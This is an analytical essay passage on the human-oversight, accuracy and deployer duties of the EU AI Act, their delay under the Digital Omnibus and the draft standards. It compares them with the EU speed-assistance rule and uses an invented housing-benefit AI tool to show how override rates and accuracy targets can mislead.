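An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of what people use it for. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists eight areas of use, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs outside approval. Coding agents are not listed as such, so a programmer who approves an agent's commands is not usually an overseer in the Act's sense. The company that develops a listed system (the provider) may decide that it poses no significant risk, but must document its reasons and register the system.

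The European Commission's *Article 14* describes five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
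- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. In other cases, the article does not require anyone to review every output or to catch any particular share of errors.

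The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system, called the deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and stop using the system if it has reason to think that normal use poses a serious enough risk.

*Article 15* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life but sets no numerical threshold. The provider must state the accuracy level and how it was measured in the instructions for use.

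### Later deadlines and older systems

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

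The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14, 15 and 26, but it weakened a separate duty to train staff in AI. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's learning, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission may also limit the oversight and accuracy duties for some products if other EU laws protect people at least as well.

Systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, and so will new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but there is no such deadline for a private employer's hiring software. The ISA rule also exempts older cars, but those cars eventually wear out. A company could keep selling an unchanged hiring tool for years, although most software needs updates, and a large update would end the exemption.

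### The two laws on five points

| | Speed assistance rule | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct limit for at least 90% of the test distance | An "appropriate" level, stated in the instructions |
| Test in real use | Compulsory drive on public roads | Allowed before sale, but not compulsory |
| Override | Always available to the driver | Overseer can disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system |
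| Off state | A constant light when fully off; back on at the next start | No specific requirement |
| Reporting | Share of driving with ISA off or overridden | Logs and reports of serious incidents, but no override rates |

The ISA rule is more specific than the AI Act about accuracy and testing, but its road test measures only whether the car displays the right speed limit. Manufacturers do not have to show that drivers notice when the displayed limit is wrong. A similar test under the AI Act could show that a hiring tool ranks candidates well without measuring whether recruiters catch its mistakes.

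The ISA rule describes the override controls in more detail than the AI Act does, but the AI Act also covers the training and authority of the person overriding. A junior official may need both to reject a computer's recommendation, whereas a driver needs neither to press the accelerator. The AI Act also provides for reversing an output later, which is impossible with a speed warning.

Even in office software, a visible off state matters to anyone checking a decision afterwards. If an official refused a claim, an appeal body would want to know whether the official had seen the AI's recommendation before deciding. Articles 14 and 26 do not specifically require a record of this, though a system's logs might include it.

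The ISA rule is also more specific on reporting, despite the limits of the manufacturers' figures. The AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. The Commission previously had the power to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan, but the Omnibus replaced this power with a duty to publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The Commission could still include override rates in the template, but providers would not have to use it.

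### Leaving the detail to standards

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Act, because the ISA rule supplies the details of a more general law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the General Safety Regulation, requires only "appropriate and effective" feedback and a way to switch ISA off. One of its recitals, reproduced by Lexaris, gives false warnings as an example of why drivers should be able to switch it off. The Commission's technical rule added the 90 per cent threshold and the warning times two years later.

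Standards are meant to supply much of this detail for the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. One reason not to put a single number in the Act itself is that competent recruiters can disagree about the best candidate, so there may be no agreed answer to check a system's advice against, as there is with a legal speed limit. Another is that some errors are worse than others. In sorting emergency calls, missing a heart attack is far worse than sending an unnecessary ambulance, so a minimum of 90 per cent accuracy would mean little unless it treated the two errors differently.

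Standards also have disadvantages. They are voluntary, though a provider that follows one the EU has officially recognised is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The ISA rule is binding and free to read, whereas the draft standard on human oversight costs at least €105.20 from DIN (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The price is small for a software company but may discourage a group that advises benefit claimants from commenting on the draft.

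The standards are also late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), two European standards organisations, decided to speed up the work by skipping the final vote on a standard if national members supported it at the enquiry stage. Comments from that stage would then have to wait for the next version, so the first version could include weaknesses that someone has already pointed out.

By July 2026 the standard on quality management had been published, but those on risk management, logging and human oversight were still in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The draft standard on human oversight was published in Germany on 7 August and was open for public comment until 7 October. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), had already published its own guideline for use until the standards are ready.

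The draft's contents list, published by DIN, suggests the standard will be more concrete than Article 14. It has separate sections on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and others on overseers' reaction time and overload. A section on testing for automation bias could become the nearest equivalent to the ISA road test, and might improve on it by testing the person as well as the machine. But the draft covers both awareness of the bias and testing for it in about a page at most. The standard's usefulness will depend largely on whether providers must measure how many errors people catch or only document that they considered the problem.

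### An AI tool for benefit claims

Annex III lists tools that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58* explains that people who apply for benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authority. In the invented example below, a city uses AI to review 10,000 housing benefit claims a month. The AI recommends a decision on each claim, and a caseworker accepts or overrides the recommendation.

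Event-based accuracy would measure how often the tool is right after a claimant's circumstances change, such as when they lose a job or a child moves out. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 claims each month have a change that affects the right decision. If the tool is right for 75 per cent of these claims and 99 per cent of the others, its overall accuracy is 96.6 per cent. A tool that merely repeated last month's decision would have a respectable overall accuracy of 90 per cent, but it would be wrong for everyone who needed a new decision.

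To calculate this score, the city would need to know the correct decisions. Experienced staff could reassess a random sample of changed claims without seeing the recommendation. To estimate an accuracy of about 75 per cent to within 3 percentage points, they would need to review around 800 claims, which would take 400 hours at half an hour each. They should count wrongful refusals and overpayments separately. People who wrongly lose their benefit are likely to complain, while those who receive too much may not notice until the city demands the money back.

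An event-based target could backfire if the city counted only changes that claimants report on time. The score would leave out people who are ill or struggle with forms. The city could raise its score by making changes harder to report, since those still reported on time would probably be the simpler cases.

The accuracy of a hiring tool may be impossible to establish, because an employer finds out how well the people it hires do the job but seldom learns whether the people it rejected would have done better. Experienced recruiters could review a sample of applications, but this would measure only how often the tool agrees with their judgement.

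The default reset would also need to work differently. ISA comes back on every time the car starts because drivers tend to switch off useful warnings. Caseworkers may be more likely to accept a recommendation too readily, so their system would hide the recommendation until they have recorded their own decision, and would restore this setting each morning if they had turned it off.

The extra step could also backfire. If it takes five minutes and a caseworker handles 20 claims a day, it adds an hour and 40 minutes to the day, and claimants wait longer for their money. Staff under pressure may enter a quick guess just to see the recommendation, much as drivers learn to silence ISA before leaving home. Using the step only for proposed refusals and changed claims would save much of the time. If the city has suspended the tool because of a fault, the tool should not turn back on automatically.

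Published override rates would let outsiders see whether caseworkers ever disagree with the tool. But two offices can have the same rate and very different results, as in the next example. Each office receives 1,000 recommendations to pay or refuse, and 100 of them are wrong.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 20 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
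| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 | 180 |

Office A's caseworkers remove more than half of the tool's errors. Office B's caseworkers override the tool as if at random and make more mistakes than it would have made alone. The published rate would not show this difference.

Judging staff by the rate would make it worse. If managers see overrides as inefficient, caseworkers will let wrong recommendations through. If managers instead expect a rate of 10 per cent as proof of independent thought, a caseworker who has found six errors in 100 claims may override four correct recommendations to reach the target. Even without a formal target, staff may guess which figure their managers want.

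A safer approach would be to publish, for each office, the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers caught and the share of right ones they kept. The city could estimate both from its sample of reviewed claims. Much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, the city could also add fictional claims with deliberately wrong recommendations, which would not put a real claimant's rent at risk. Managers should not use the results to rank individual caseworkers, who might then look for the planted claims instead of reading every claim carefully.

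### The case against human oversight duties

Some critics doubt that people can do what Article 14 expects of them. Walter, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" that lets them stop worrying about the AI. People often can't tell how a model reached its result, which makes the result hard to judge.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. They argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. They also ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it.

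The experiments on AI advice support them. Wrong recommendations misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their 20 hours of AI training. A warning in the benefit tool's manual would probably help less than that training. The provider also does not control how many claims the city gives each caseworker, which may matter more than the manual.

Awareness is also difficult to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) is about this problem. An inspector can easily check that the tool has a stop button and that staff attended a course, but not whether a caseworker was still alert to automation bias at the end of a long day. Counting how many planted errors caseworkers catch would give better evidence, though it costs more and the result may not hold in another office.

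Another objection is that oversight protects the organisation more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A caseworker with six minutes per claim could easily become one. Drivers are at less risk, because they can usually check the dashboard against a sign. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that oversight requirements can also make flawed government algorithms seem acceptable. He would require agencies to show that oversight works before relying on it.

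The Act partly answers this objection. Article 14 presents human oversight as a way to deal particularly with risks that remain after the other requirements have been applied, so a provider cannot excuse an inaccurate tool by pointing to the caseworker's oversight. Article 26 requires the city to give its overseers enough authority and support. The city could hardly argue that it had done so if it penalised staff for overriding the tool or gave them no time to read the claims.

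These replies are stronger against the charge of shifting blame than against the charge that oversight fails. The city may share the responsibility, but the claimant still loses the benefit if nobody notices the error. As long as the Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy has no agreed meaning, more may depend on the caseworker than lawmakers intended.

Removing the caseworker would not solve the problem either, because a person can notice that a claimant has misunderstood a question or that a new court ruling has made the tool's advice out of date. The example of Office A also shows that overseers can prevent many errors if they know which recommendations to reject. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. This would be a modest improvement, and the standards bodies could make it before the duties apply.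 Requiring evidence that overseers catch errors, as Green suggests, would go further, and some systems would probably not meet the requirement.
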